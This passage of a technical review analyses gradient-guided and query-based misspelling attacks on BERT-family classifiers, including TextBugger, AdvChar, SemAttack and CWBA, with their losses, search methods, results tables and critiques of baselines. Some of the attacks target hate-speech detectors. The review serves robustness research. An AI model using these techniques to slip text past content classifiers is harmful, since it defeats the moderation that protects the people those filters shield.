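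The comparison is rough, because the scores differ and Kumar and colleagues also put noise in the training data, which may have made BERT more resistant to typos. Still, it suggests that searching among typos does much more damage than choosing them at random, even with no guidance about which word to misspell. Random typos were also damaging at higher rates. With 10% of characters replaced, the F1 score was 0.70 on SST-2 and fell from 0.93 to 0.62 on IMDB's longer film reviews.

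#### Transfer to recurrent networks

Sun and colleagues also fed the typos chosen for BERT to two recurrent classifiers. With one typo, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.0% for a model with word vectors and from 85.7% to 79.8% for a model with added character information. BERT fell to 70.3% on the same test. The attack searched for typos that break BERT, and a search aimed at the recurrent networks would probably have found others that break them, so this comparison does not establish that the recurrent networks are more robust.

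These results also give little support to Sun and colleagues' suggestion that character information makes a model more robust. The two recurrent models were already 0.3 points apart on clean text, and the typo widened the gap to only 0.8 points.

### TextBugger and two attacks on BERT

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) had already used gradients to rank words in older networks. The white-box version of the attack ranks words by the derivative of the classifier's confidence with respect to each one. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it generates five candidate "bugs" for each. Four are character edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, and replacing a character with a lookalike or neighbouring one. The fifth replaces the whole word with one that has a similar vector. The attack runs the classifier on all five and keeps the one that lowers confidence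 most, provided the text stays similar enough to the original.

On the 10,662 short reviews of the MR dataset, the attack turned 85.1% of a CNN's correct answers and 80.2% of an LSTM's into wrong ones, changing about one word in ten. On IMDB, it succeeded on 90.5% and 86.7%, changing 4.2% and 6.9% of the words respectively. A baseline that altered a random tenth of the words succeeded less than 2% of the time in all four cases.

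That gap overstates the gradient's contribution if the baseline did not also pick the best of five bugs for each word. The paper describes the baseline only as a random selection of words to modify. Most misspellings are unknown words to the target models, so the attack's success depends mostly on choosing the right words to misspell. TextBugger's white-box experiments did not include BERT, and its success rates are not directly comparable with BERT's results under a one- or two-edit limit.

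White-box attacks on BERT can use attention scores, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, instead of gradients. Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022), in *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, ranked words by these scores and misspelled the highest-ranked ones with edits in the style of Pruthi and colleagues. The success rate was 73.1% on the German dataset HASOC 2019 and 93.5% on GermEval 2021, also in German. The classifiers' clean accuracies were 84% and 69%, so accuracy under attack was about 23% and 4.5%. Replacing or inserting whole words was much less successful, at most 8.5% on HASOC and 60.3% on GermEval.

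These results extend the evidence that misspellings break BERT to a second language. They don't show how few misspellings are needed, because the attack could change many words, and one of the printed examples contains at least ten misspellings. Khan and colleagues also did not compare ranking words by attention with ranking them by gradients or choosing them at random, so we can't tell how much the attention ranking helped.

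*Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to attack a BERT classifier of tweets, but it replaced whole words with synonyms rather than editing characters. It scored each word by averaging the gradients of its subwords. Spelling mistakes in the tweets were corrected before the attack. The attack succeeded on 64.86% of the tweets that BERT had labeled negative, and overall accuracy fell from 80.33% to 70.29%. Some replacements also changed the meaning, as when "pretty bad quality" became "awesomely iffy quality". The result is further evidence that gradients can find important words in BERT's input, but it doesn't show whether BERT is vulnerable to misspellings.

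### What a gradient adds when it only ranks words

In Adv-BERT, using the gradient to choose which word to misspell more than tripled the success rate of a single typo compared with choosing at random. But random choice is a weak baseline, and an attacker can also rank words without gradients. In 2019 Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's deletion-based ranking by replacing it with random choice while altering the same share of words. BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews was 11.5% with the ranking and 68.3% without it. On AG News it was 12.5% and 80.8%. An attacker can get most of the benefit of knowing which words matter by deleting words and observing how the output changes.

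People can also guess the important words fairly well. *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems* (2022) describes a study in which people chose the words they would disguise in a post. Across four datasets, disguising those words degraded hate-speech detectors almost as much as a white-box attack did.

The gradient's clearer benefit is speed. It ranks every word with one forward and one backward pass, whereas deletion needs a forward pass for each word. This saves a larger share of the total when the attack then tries fewer candidates. TextFooler averaged 166 queries to attack BERT on reviews of about 20 words, so ranking accounted for only about an eighth of them. An attack that tries five bugs per word, as TextBugger does, would save a much larger share on a long text. If it altered nine words in a 215-word review, testing the bugs would take about 45 passes, and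 ranking by deletion would add another 215.

It is still unclear whether gradients also give a better ranking. TextFooler had a success rate of 99.7% against an LSTM on IMDB, compared with 86.7% for white-box TextBugger, but the two attacks make different edits, so the gap is weak evidence about which one ranks words better. Settling the question for BERT would require ranking the words of the same sentences both by gradient and by deletion, applying the same typos, and counting the errors found and the passes used, which none of these experiments did.

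## AdvChar against Chinese BERT, which reads single characters

In the Chinese version of BERT, nearly every token is a single Chinese character. Replacing one character changes only one row of the input matrix, whereas the typo in "boston" turned one row into three. As in English, the gradient has an entry for every vocabulary item at every position, but most of the items in the Chinese vocabulary are characters, so an attacker gets the character gradient that English BERT lacks.

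This makes Chinese BERT a useful test. Like English BERT-base, it has 12 layers, and it was pretrained in the same way, so it should also resist attacks like HotFlip if pretraining is what protects BERT. It should be easy to break if the main obstacle is the tokenizer.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020) tested their AdvChar attack on two Chinese BERT classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*. Replacing two or three characters per text made the classifiers mislabel every text they had originally classified correctly.

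### How AdvChar searches

HotFlip scores direct swaps of one character for another. AdvChar instead moves gradually through the embedding space, where each character is a point with 768 coordinates, and repeatedly checks which characters are closest.

Let e be the embeddings of the original text and e* a perturbation of the same size, which starts at zero. In each round, AdvChar adds e* to e and replaces every position with the character whose embedding is nearest to the result. While the perturbation at a position is small, the nearest character is still the original one. AdvChar then runs the classifier on the resulting text x′, computes a loss and adjusts e* to reduce it, for up to 100 rounds. The loss is

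L(e*) = ‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

The first term is the length of the perturbation. It pulls e* back toward zero, so most characters stay as they were. The second term measures how far the classifier is from making a mistake. If f(x′)ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for category i and y is the correct category, then for an attack that accepts any wrong answer

g(x′) = max[ f(x′)_y − max_{i≠y} f(x′)ᵢ , −κ ]

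Suppose a title scores 6 for Society and 2 for Entertainment, the runner-up, so g is 4. If an edit changes the scores to 1 and 4, g falls to −3 and the classifier is wrong. The constant κ limits how far lowering g can reduce the loss. With κ = 5, once the wrong category leads by 5, only shrinking the perturbation lowers the loss further. A lead of 5 makes the wrong category about 148 times (e⁵) as probable as the correct one, so the loss is lower for confident errors than for narrow ones. The constant c sets the balance between lowering g and keeping the perturbation small.

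A targeted attack is meant to make the model predict a specific wrong category t. It uses the same loss, with g measuring how far t's score is below the highest score among the other categories.

Wang, Pan and colleagues adapted this loss from an attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016. To apply it to text, AdvChar looks up the nearest character, so a tiny change in e* usually leaves x′ unchanged, and g(x′) has no useful derivative with respect to e*. The paper does not explain how AdvChar solves this problem. AdvChar presumably uses a common shortcut, taking the gradient at the embeddings of the chosen characters and applying it to e* as if the look-up were not there.

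### Results on titles and account descriptions

One classifier sorts news titles from the THUCTC collection into 14 topics. The other sorts descriptions of finance accounts on WeChat, about 94 characters long on average, into 11 types. These are the 2020 results with c and κ both set to 5:

| | THUCTC news titles | WeChat finance descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Success rate, any wrong category | 100% | 100% |
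| Average edits | 1.583 | 2.573 |
| Success rate, chosen wrong category | 94.1% | 100% |
| Average edits | 2.924 | 6.364 |
| Success rate, random replacement | 4.0% (2 edits) | 0.6% (3 edits) |

The success rates for random replacement are lower than the classifiers' error rates on clean text (8.2% and 11.4%), so the success rates must exclude texts the classifier already got wrong. Accuracy on both datasets is therefore zero under AdvChar and about 88% under random replacement.

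The edit counts depend on how confident the model's error must be. With c at 10, raising the confidence parameter κ from 5 to 10 increased the average on WeChat from 2.599 edits to 4.282. Some texts may therefore need fewer edits than the table shows. The targeted results are also best cases, because Wang, Pan and colleagues chose the target categories that gave the highest success rates. With a different rule for choosing the target, the attack on the titles succeeded 90.3% of the time and needed an average of 4.543 edits.

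Random replacement is a very weak baseline. It swaps two or three characters for random ones with dissimilar embeddings and makes only one attempt, while AdvChar can run the classifier 100 times on each text. If every title had the same 4% chance of failing on each random attempt, 100 attempts would break about 98% of them. The real figure would be lower because some titles are surely much harder to break than others. Still, a good part of the gap between 4% and 100% could come from the number of attempts. Wang, Pan and colleagues did not test an attack that made as many attempts without gradients.

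The altered texts also caused errors in BERT classifiers with different parameters. On WeChat, a second classifier's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 55.2% on texts from the untargeted attack and to 14.3% on texts from the targeted one. On the news titles, accuracy was 56.9% on untargeted texts and 49.1% on targeted ones. Targeted texts probably transfer better partly because they contain more edits. Since the texts transfer, an attacker without access to a classifier's parameters could train a similar classifier and use it to create them.

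### One character can be a whole word

Wang, Pan and colleagues asked ten volunteers, all native speakers, to label 50 original and 50 altered WeChat descriptions by choosing between the correct category and a wrong one. They got 84% right on the originals and 80% on the altered texts. BERT's accuracy on the same comparison fell from 82% to 0%.

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so if the volunteers guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answer for about 68% of the originals and 60% of the altered texts. That is still a small loss, but these descriptions are long and repetitive. In one, the attack changes the account's name from Wangfubao to Wangfuqi, and the correct name follows immediately.

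The study did not cover news titles, where an edit removes a much larger share of the text. One 16-character title reports the arrest of five youths for robbing a shop and killing its female owner. AdvChar replaces the character for "female" with the surname Yu, so the victim becomes "owner Yu", and the classifier switches from Society to Entertainment. The classifier is clearly wrong, since the title still reports a crime. But the edit has also replaced the owner's sex with a surname. A reader can recover the original word from an English typo such as "femalle", but would have no reason to suspect a misprint here.

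Other altered titles are less clear-cut:

- In a title about a bond-market recovery, "bond market" becomes "Hong Kong market", and the classifier switches from Finance to Stocks. Some readers might agree with it.
- One wrong character in Berlusconi's name moves a story about his divorce settlement from Politics to Society. A reader who fails to recognise the name could reasonably choose Society as well.
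- A title about a teacher demanding deposits from weak students moves from Society to Education, which is arguably a better label for the original too.
- In a sports title, the score "15 to 7" becomes "1568 7", and the classifier chooses Lottery. The replacement is the number 68, which seems to be a single token. The "edit distance" in the paper therefore counts tokens, and this edit has a Levenshtein distance of 2.

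Wang, Pan and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on particular characters instead of understanding the sentence. In the training titles, the surname Yu appears only in entertainment news, as part of a celebrity's name. A single English letter could hardly signal one topic so strongly, because every letter appears in every topic. Replacing a Chinese character is often closer to replacing an English word, so 1.583 edits per title are not equivalent to 1.583 English typos.

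### HotFlip and look-alike characters

Wang, Pan and colleagues argue that HotFlip is inefficient in Chinese because it must consider thousands of common characters instead of 26 letters. This objection is weak because a larger alphabet only enlarges the multiplication that turns the gradient into scores, and HotFlip still makes two passes through the network. For a 13-character title and 5,178 candidate characters, that multiplication takes roughly 50 million individual multiplications, while one forward pass through BERT's layers takes more than a billion.

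HotFlip runs on Chinese BERT. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used it as a baseline on the same two datasets. HotFlip overturned 81.4% of correct answers on the news titles, changing 21.7% of the tokens, and 95.2% on WeChat, changing 11.4%.

SemAttack searches the same way as AdvChar, but it chooses only from a short list of replacements for each character. One version allows only characters that look like the original or sound the same, about eight or nine options per character. These resemble the mistakes Chinese writers make, so this version is a much better test of misspelling than AdvChar. It succeeded on 96.6% of the titles, changing 20.1% of the tokens (between two and three characters), and on 86.0% of the WeChat descriptions, changing 7.2% (about seven characters). Accuracy under attack was about 3% on the titles and 12% on the descriptions.

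The attack's success on Chinese BERT therefore does not depend on turning "female" into a surname. On the titles, the look-alike version beat HotFlip, even though HotFlip could choose any character, including all the look-alikes. Some of HotFlip's failures there must therefore come from its search rather than from robustness in BERT.

In the 2022 human study, volunteers chose the correct label from two options for 94.0% of original titles and 93.7% of altered ones. The altered titles came from a version of SemAttack that could also use synonyms and words with similar contextual meanings, so the result does not apply directly to the look-alike version, and even less to AdvChar.

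The SemAttack experiments also roughly indicate how much a subword tokenizer hinders this kind of search. In English, with a short list of typos for each word, the attack succeeded against BERT on only 42.4% of Yelp reviews and 21.2% of sentence pairs from SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. A typo that splits into several subwords has no single embedding for the search to end up near, and the paper does not explain how the attack handles such typos. The texts and tasks also differ from the Chinese ones. The lower rates are poor evidence that English BERT is more robust, because Pruthi and colleagues' exhaustive search made BERT wrong on about half of the examples it had answered correctly, using a single typo in each.

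The same English attack succeeded more often against an LSTM with an attention layer, on 67.2% of Yelp reviews and 53.8% of SNLI pairs. But it also changed about three times as many words on Yelp (14.7% compared with 4.7%) and nearly twice as many on SNLI, so the attacks on the two models were not equal.

#### Attacks without gradients

In *RoChBert*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked Chinese BERT using only queries, again replacing characters with ones that look or sound similar. With at most 20% of the characters changed, a version of TextBugger succeeded on 69.3% of product and hotel reviews and 43.2% of news texts. Choosing positions at random succeeded on only 8.2% and 2.6%, respectively. These substitutions can therefore often succeed without gradients if the attacker finds the right positions. The success rates are lower than SemAttack's, but the classifiers and texts were different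 and SemAttack had no fixed 20% limit, so the gap does not show how much gradients help.

Some of the weakness seems to arise because ordinary Chinese BERT stores characters as separate entries, with nothing to indicate that two of them sound alike. RoChBert adds a network of 7,707 characters linked by sound or shape and trains the model on attacked texts. TextBugger's success rates fell to 34.9% on reviews and 9.1% on news, with almost no change in clean accuracy. On film reviews, a simple version of the character network reduced the success rate from 60.2% to 50.3% without any attacked texts in training.

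*Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (2021) describes a tokenizer that first converts each character to its romanized pronunciation, so swapping in a character with the same romanization leaves the model's input unchanged. Randomly making such swaps in 37.5% of the characters reduced ordinary character-based BERT's accuracy from 64.1% to 25.2%, while AdvChar reduced accuracy to zero with far fewer edits.

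### English models that read characters or bytes

Several pretrained models read English without subwords, and HotFlip's formula applies to them with one change. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the embeddings of the two characters or bytes, instead of by a one-hot flip vector. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this form to choose replacement tokens in a model's written reasoning, aiming to make the text less useful for training another model.

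*CANINE* (Clark, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) introduced an encoder that reads Unicode characters. Eight hash functions each select 96 numbers for a character, and together these form its embedding, so even a character unseen in training has one. A convolution then merges the sequence four characters at a time, and a 12-layer transformer like BERT's processes the result. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model that reads UTF-8 bytes, which have only 256 possible values. An English letter is one byte, so an attacker can replace it with a single flip. A Chinese character is usually three bytes, and the attacker has to avoid combinations that are not valid text.

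The effect of an insertion is harder to estimate in CANINE and ByT5 than in the CNN-LSTM that HotFlip originally attacked. The CNN-LSTM gave each word its own character slots, so an inserted letter shifted only the rest of that word, whereas in CANINE and ByT5 it shifts everything that follows. In CANINE, it also changes which characters the convolution groups together, a mild version of retokenization.

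*CharacterBERT* (2020) avoids this problem. It builds each word's vector from the word's letters and passes the vectors to a transformer, which makes it the pretrained model most similar to the one HotFlip attacked. *CharBERT* is a less direct fit because it keeps BERT's subwords and adds a second channel for characters. The formula would account for an edit's effect through the character channel but not for the effect of retokenization.

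There appears to be no published gradient-guided character attack on CANINE, ByT5 or CharacterBERT, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The existing tests of these models use random noise, which can miss vulnerability to guided attacks. A Chinese BERT classifier withstood 96% of random replacements but failed on every text under AdvChar.

Models that read characters usually do somewhat better than BERT under random noise. In the 2020 CharacterBERT experiments, CharacterBERT and BERT were less than 1 F1 point apart on clean medical sentence pairs, but CharacterBERT was about 5 points ahead when each word had a 40% chance of containing a one-edit misspelling. In the CharBERT experiments from the same year, random versions of Pruthi and colleagues' four edits reduced BERT's performance by more than 30%, and CharBERT had the smallest drop of the models tested.

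The evidence on ByT5 is mixed. Xue and colleagues reported in 2021 that it was much more robust to noise than mT5, its subword counterpart. *MANTa* (2022) compared it with T5, another subword model, by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing 5% to 15% of the bytes. The two models performed similarly when the noise appeared only at test time, but ByT5 did better when the training data contained the same noise. These results suggest that reading bytes helps a model learn to handle misspellings but provides little protection by itself.

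Later work has shifted to generative models. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to suffer more from typos than those that split them into smaller pieces. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte-level model with 7 billion parameters solved fewer programming problems than a subword model on clean prompts (26.2% against 32.9%) but scored higher on altered ones (18.7 against 14.9). The largest gap came from changes to spacing and indentation, so the result is weak evidence about misspelled words.

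*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) tested a new byte-level design on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, using both clean text and text with alterations such as deleted letters and random capitals. Average accuracy was 29.00% for the new design and 27.73% for a standard transformer. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so neither model had much accuracy to lose.

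## CWBA: changing characters through subword gradients

Chinese BERT has a character gradient because most of its tokens are single characters. English BERT's vocabulary also includes short pieces that can continue a word, including all 26 letters and 438 of the 676 two-letter combinations. Swapping one of these pieces for another changes a letter or two inside a word, and BERT has a gradient for that swap.

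Liu and colleagues' 2022 attack, CWBA (character-level white-box attack), ranks the words of a text by gradient, splits the top-ranked words into pieces, and uses gradient descent to find replacement pieces that make BERT fail but still look like typos. A single replacement can insert, delete, swap or change letters.

### Choosing the words and cutting them up

CWBA computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the embedding of every subword piece in the text, then ranks each word by the average length of its pieces' gradients. Adv-BERT instead ranked each word by its most sensitive piece. When the task is to classify a whole text, CWBA starts with the two top-ranked words and adds more, up to 15, until BERT gives a wrong answer.

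A word that BERT tokenizes as a single piece has no middle piece to swap, so CWBA first splits it. It finds the longest vocabulary piece in the first half of the word and the longest in the second half, and BERT's ordinary tokenizer then splits whatever lies between them. In Liu and colleagues' example, "dallas" becomes da, ##ll, ##as. The search can change ##ll but not the outer pieces, so the word keeps its beginning and end.

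CWBA favors long outer pieces because the tokenizer will split the altered text again, and a short piece can easily merge with neighboring letters. Longer pieces merge less often because few long strings are in the vocabulary. The vocabulary contains 65% of the possible two-letter continuations, 8% of the three-letter ones, and about 0.3% of the four-letter ones.

BERT normally represents a common name like Dallas as one token. CWBA splits the name in advance to approximate how the tokenizer will split the misspelled version, then computes gradients for those fragments instead of the intact word. However, the tokenizer may split the final spelling differently.

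### From a choice to a mixture

Gradient descent can't choose directly among separate vocabulary entries. CWBA borrows a solution from GBDA, a token-level attack that Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. GBDA gives every entry a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and feeds the model the weighted average of the entries' embeddings. A mixture of 70% ##ll and 30% ##11 doesn't correspond to any text, but the transformer layers can process any vector, and the loss has a derivative with respect to every score.

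GBDA uses such a mixture at every position in the text and replaces whole tokens, penalizing unlikely wording and changes in meaning. These penalties don't always preserve the facts. In one AG News item, the EU's "accession talks with Turkey" became "accession talks with Barcelona". CWBA uses mixtures only for the middle pieces of the chosen words, and its penalties are based on each word's appearance and length.

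Both attacks compute the weights with a method that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had already applied a related technique to text classifiers, training a separate network to choose the edits. The weight of piece j is

w_j = exp((φ_j + g_j)/T) / Σ_v exp((φ_v + g_v)/T)

where φ_j is the piece's score, g_j is random noise, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature T controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose the vocabulary had only three candidates for the middle of "dallas", with these invented scores and no noise:

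| Piece | Score | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ##ll | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| ##11 | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| ##ver | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

If shifting weight from ##ll to ##11 would lower the loss, gradient descent raises the score of ##11 and lowers that of ##ll. Liu and colleagues kept the temperature T at 1 throughout. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high T and lowered it gradually, although a fixed value of 1 was enough for one of their tasks.

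The noise slightly changes the mixture at each step. Jang and colleagues draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and set g = −log(−log u). With this noise, ##ver would have the highest noisy score 9% of the time, matching its weight at T = 1. Liu and colleagues write that g itself is uniform between 0 and 1. In that case ##ver could never have the highest noisy score, because its original score is 2 points below that of ##ll and the noise can close a gap of at most 1.

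This may be a mistake in the write-up, since the standard formula also starts from a uniformly distributed random number. If the experiments did use uniform noise, the search explored fewer alternatives than it should have. The reported successes would still be valid, because they depend on how BERT classifies the finished text.

The starting scores are also unclear. Guo and colleagues start the original token at 12 or 15 and every other token at 0. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries and no noise, a score of 12 gives the original token roughly 84% of the weight. Liu and colleagues describe the starting scores as one-hot, meaning 1 for the original piece and 0 for the rest. Scores of exactly 1 and 0 would spread the weight almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, so their code probably scales the scores up.

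### The loss and the penalties

A mixture of subwords can fool BERT even when no single subword in it would. CWBA therefore adds the adversarial loss for the mixture to the loss for the top-weighted subword alone. Picking the top subword has no useful derivative, so CWBA uses the mixture's derivative instead. Jang and colleagues call this the straight-through estimator.

The adversarial loss is the same margin loss that AdvChar uses, with κ added so that it can't fall below zero:

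ℓ_adv = max(p_y − max_{k≠y} p_k + κ, 0)

Here p_k is BERT's raw score for category k, and y is the correct category. For whole texts κ is 7, so the search continues until a wrong category scores 7 points higher than the correct one. This margin probably helps the error survive the final tokenization, but it may also require more edits.

The visual penalty discourages replacements that look different from the original piece. Liu and colleagues drew every vocabulary piece in Helvetica and used ResNet50, an image-recognition network, to turn each drawing into a vector. The penalty is the distance between the original piece's vector and the weighted average of the candidates' vectors. Replacing ##ll with ##11 should therefore add only a small penalty.

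The length penalty is the difference between the original piece's length and the mixture's average length. In the example above, at T = 1, the average length is 2.09 letters because ##ver has three, so the penalty is 0.09. Averaging has a loophole, since an even mixture of one-letter and three-letter pieces has no length penalty as a replacement for a two-letter piece. The full loss is

ℓ_adv + 0.1 · ℓ_vis + 2 · ℓ_len

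After 300 steps of gradient descent, CWBA samples a piece from the mixture for each altered position. If it draws ##11 for "dallas", the word becomes "da11as", at edit distance 2. BERT's tokenizer then splits the new text, and BERT classifies it. If the answer is still correct, CWBA adds another word and searches again. (The published pseudocode does this when the adversarial loss is below κ, which seems to be the wrong way round, because a low loss means that BERT is failing.)

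### Results on BERT

Liu and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT classifiers on 1,000 test texts from each of four datasets: AG News, the Yelp and IMDB reviews, and DBPedia, another topic-classification task. DeepWordBug, the character-level baseline, is a query-based attack that finds the important words and then misspells them at random. These are the 2022 results:

| | AG News | Yelp | IMDB | DBPedia |
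|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.1% | 97.3% | 93.0% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy under CWBA | 3.2% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Edit distance, CWBA | 17.3 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 19.1 |
| Queries, CWBA | 6.1 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Accuracy under DeepWordBug | 23.7% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 19.4% |
| Edit distance, DeepWordBug | 23.4 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 34.5 |
| Queries, DeepWordBug | 319 | 543 | 134 | 453 |

On AG News, CWBA's success rate works out to 96.6%, compared with 75.1% for DeepWordBug. CWBA also made fewer edits on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues take the gap as evidence of the advantages of white-box attacks, but DeepWordBug doesn't search for effective letters at all. A query-based attack that tested several misspellings of each word might close much of the gap without using gradients.

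CWBA uses far more computation than its query counts suggest. One round of its search takes 300 optimization steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through BERT. A round therefore uses about as many forward passes as DeepWordBug's 319 queries, plus 300 backward passes. The 6.1 queries can't include these steps and probably count only the finished texts that CWBA submits to BERT. If each of those texts followed a full round, the average attack on AG News took about 1,800 forward passes and as many backward passes.

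*WADBERT* (2026), which tests a detector of web attacks, warns against making the same comparison between another gradient-based attack and query-based ones. Running times are easier to compare. In 2024 Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that CWBA took an average of 174 seconds per AG News text, while DeepWordBug took 0.8 seconds. CWBA's success rate in their test was lower, at 86.7%. Tuning this type of attack can also take a lot of computation. *SPARTA* (2025) used GBDA as a baseline against models that segment images from text prompts, and the search for good settings took about 31 hours on 24 A100 GPUs.

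CWBA and GBDA reduce BERT's accuracy to almost the same level. In Liu and colleagues' 2022 comparison, accuracy on AG News fell to 3.2% under CWBA and 3.5% under GBDA. Guo and colleagues had reported figures for GBDA in 2021 that were lower than CWBA's, at 2.5% on AG News and 3.0% on IMDB, where CWBA's figure was 5.4%. The evidence therefore doesn't show that CWBA succeeds on more texts, but it clearly makes smaller changes, with an edit distance of 17.3 on AG News compared with GBDA's 76.3.

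### Names and other entities

CWBA also works on tasks where the model labels individual words. In entity recognition, the model marks names of things such as people, places and organizations. In slot filling, it picks out details in a request, such as a flight's destination. For these tasks, CWBA alters one or two words, and its success rate is the share of entities, rather than whole inputs, whose predicted labels change.

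The 2022 results below are BERT's F1 scores before and after the attack. Zéroe is a query-based attack. Liu and colleagues used its visual version, which relies on lookalike characters.

| Dataset | Clean F1 | F1 under CWBA | Edits per entity | F1 under DeepWordBug | F1 under Zéroe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (slot filling) | 96.7 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| SNIPS (slot filling) | 95.8 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 29.5 | 25.3 |
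| CoNLL-2003 (entities) | 93.2 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 38.4 | 33.5 |
| OntoNotes (entities) | 87.6 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 26.3 | 18.4 |

CWBA changed the predictions for 86.3% to 96.2% of entities. In one sentence from OntoNotes, replacing the e in "French" with a euro sign made BERT label the word as an organization instead of a nationality.

These attacks fit the usual idea of a small change better than the attacks on whole texts do, because two edits account for most of their effect. But an entity's label is also an easier target than a news item's topic, because much of the evidence for the label comes from the entity's own spelling, while the evidence for the topic is spread across many words.

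### BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT

Liu and colleagues ran CWBA on three other pretrained transformers in 2022. Each cell below shows accuracy (or F1, for ATIS and OntoNotes) before and after the attack, with the average edit distance in brackets.

| Model | AG News | Yelp | ATIS | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.1 → 3.2 (17.3) | 97.3 → 4.0 (18.5) | 96.7 → 9.3 (2.0) | 87.6 → 5.8 (2.1) |
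| RoBERTa | 94.7 → 7.5 (20.1) | 97.2 → 8.4 (21.1) | 96.6 → 13.0 (2.5) | 87.7 → 17.0 (2.2) |
| XLNet | 94.6 → 4.6 (16.8) | 96.5 → 5.5 (19.1) | 96.2 → 16.6 (3.2) | 87.6 → 7.1 (2.5) |
| ALBERT | 93.8 → 2.8 (14.5) | 96.9 → 3.7 (15.6) | 96.3 → 2.2 (2.0) | 87.3 → 0 (1.6) |

ALBERT was the most vulnerable to CWBA on all four datasets. RoBERTa was the most robust on three of them, even though CWBA made more edits to its inputs than to BERT's, but none of the four models kept more than 8.4% accuracy on whole texts. Adversarial training improved accuracy much more than the choice of model did, raising BERT's accuracy under CWBA on AG News to 60.3%.

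The ranking may partly reflect how well CWBA suits each model. A model's vocabulary determines which misspellings the attack can produce, so a model can look robust just because its vocabulary contains few useful replacements. Tokenizer conventions don't explain the whole ranking, though. XLNet and ALBERT both mark the start of a word instead of its continuation, but XLNet had the highest score under attack on ATIS and ALBERT had the lowest.

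### What the gradient contributes

To see which parts of CWBA matter, Liu and colleagues changed or removed them one at a time. These are their 2022 results for BERT on AG News:

| Version | Accuracy under attack | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full CWBA | 3.2% | 17.3 |
| Randomly chosen words | 54.2% | 26.7 |
| No visual penalty | 2.7% | 25.6 |
| No length penalty | 3.0% | 26.7 |
| Neither penalty | 2.4% | 37.8 |

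CWBA's success depends by far the most on which words it misspells. When it picks words at random instead of those with the largest gradients, its success rate falls from 96.6% to about 43%, even though it makes more edits. The penalties more than halve the number of edits while barely weakening the attack.

Choosing words at random also weakened the attack on CoNLL-2003, where BERT kept an F1 score of 59.4, compared with 9.1 under the full attack. This is less surprising, because a randomly chosen word often isn't part of an entity. The 9.1 conflicts with the 14.4 reported for the full attack in the main CoNLL results. The edit distances also differ slightly (2.7 and 2.9), and Liu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The attack is much weaker with random word choice whichever score is used for comparison.

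The ablation leaves out the most useful test for character attacks, which would keep the gradient-ranked words but pick the middle pieces at random. Without it, we can't tell how much the 300 steps of gradient descent add beyond misspelling the right words. DeepWordBug is the closest comparison, since it makes random misspellings in important words, but it also ranks the words differently.

### When the tokenizer splits the word differently

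BERT sometimes reads different pieces from the ones CWBA chooses. If the search replaces the middle of "boston" to get bo, ##sl, ##on, the text contains "boslon", which the tokenizer splits into bos and ##lon. BERT then receives two pieces that the search never evaluated together.

In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that the tokenizer split 31.2% of words into different pieces than intended, but this caused only about 3% of attacks to fail. They attribute 35% of failures to this retokenization and the other 65% to poor optimization. If the 3% refers to all attacks, these figures imply that about 8.6% of attacks failed. That is close to the average failure rate of 7.5% across the eight datasets, so this reading is probably right.

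Guo and colleagues had seen the same effect in GBDA, where "jui" and "cy" join to form "juicy", which is then split into "juic" and "y". They reported a token error rate of only about 2%. The rate is probably lower because GBDA often replaces one word with another, while CWBA is designed to produce strings that aren't words.

The low failure rate suggests that the exact pieces often don't matter much. "Boslon" doesn't contain the token for "boston" however the tokenizer splits it, and losing that token may be enough to mislead BERT. If so, optimizing the middle pieces may contribute less to the attack than CWBA's design implies. But the wide safety margin in the loss could also explain why errors survive retokenization, because a text misclassified by a margin of 7 points can lose several points and still be misclassified.

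### Is 17 edits still a small change?

Liu and colleagues asked three people to label original and attacked texts, 100 from each of four datasets, and then to find and correct the altered words. (The text of the paper lists DBPedia as one of the datasets, but the results table has Yelp instead.) These are the 2022 results:

| | ATIS | SNIPS | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score, original text | 97.2 | 96.3 | 91.2 | 90.3 |
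| Human score, attacked text | 94.5 | 92.1 | 82.2 | 80.8 |
| Altered words identified | 99.1% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Altered words corrected | 93.3% | 90.5% | 83.1% | 82.4% |

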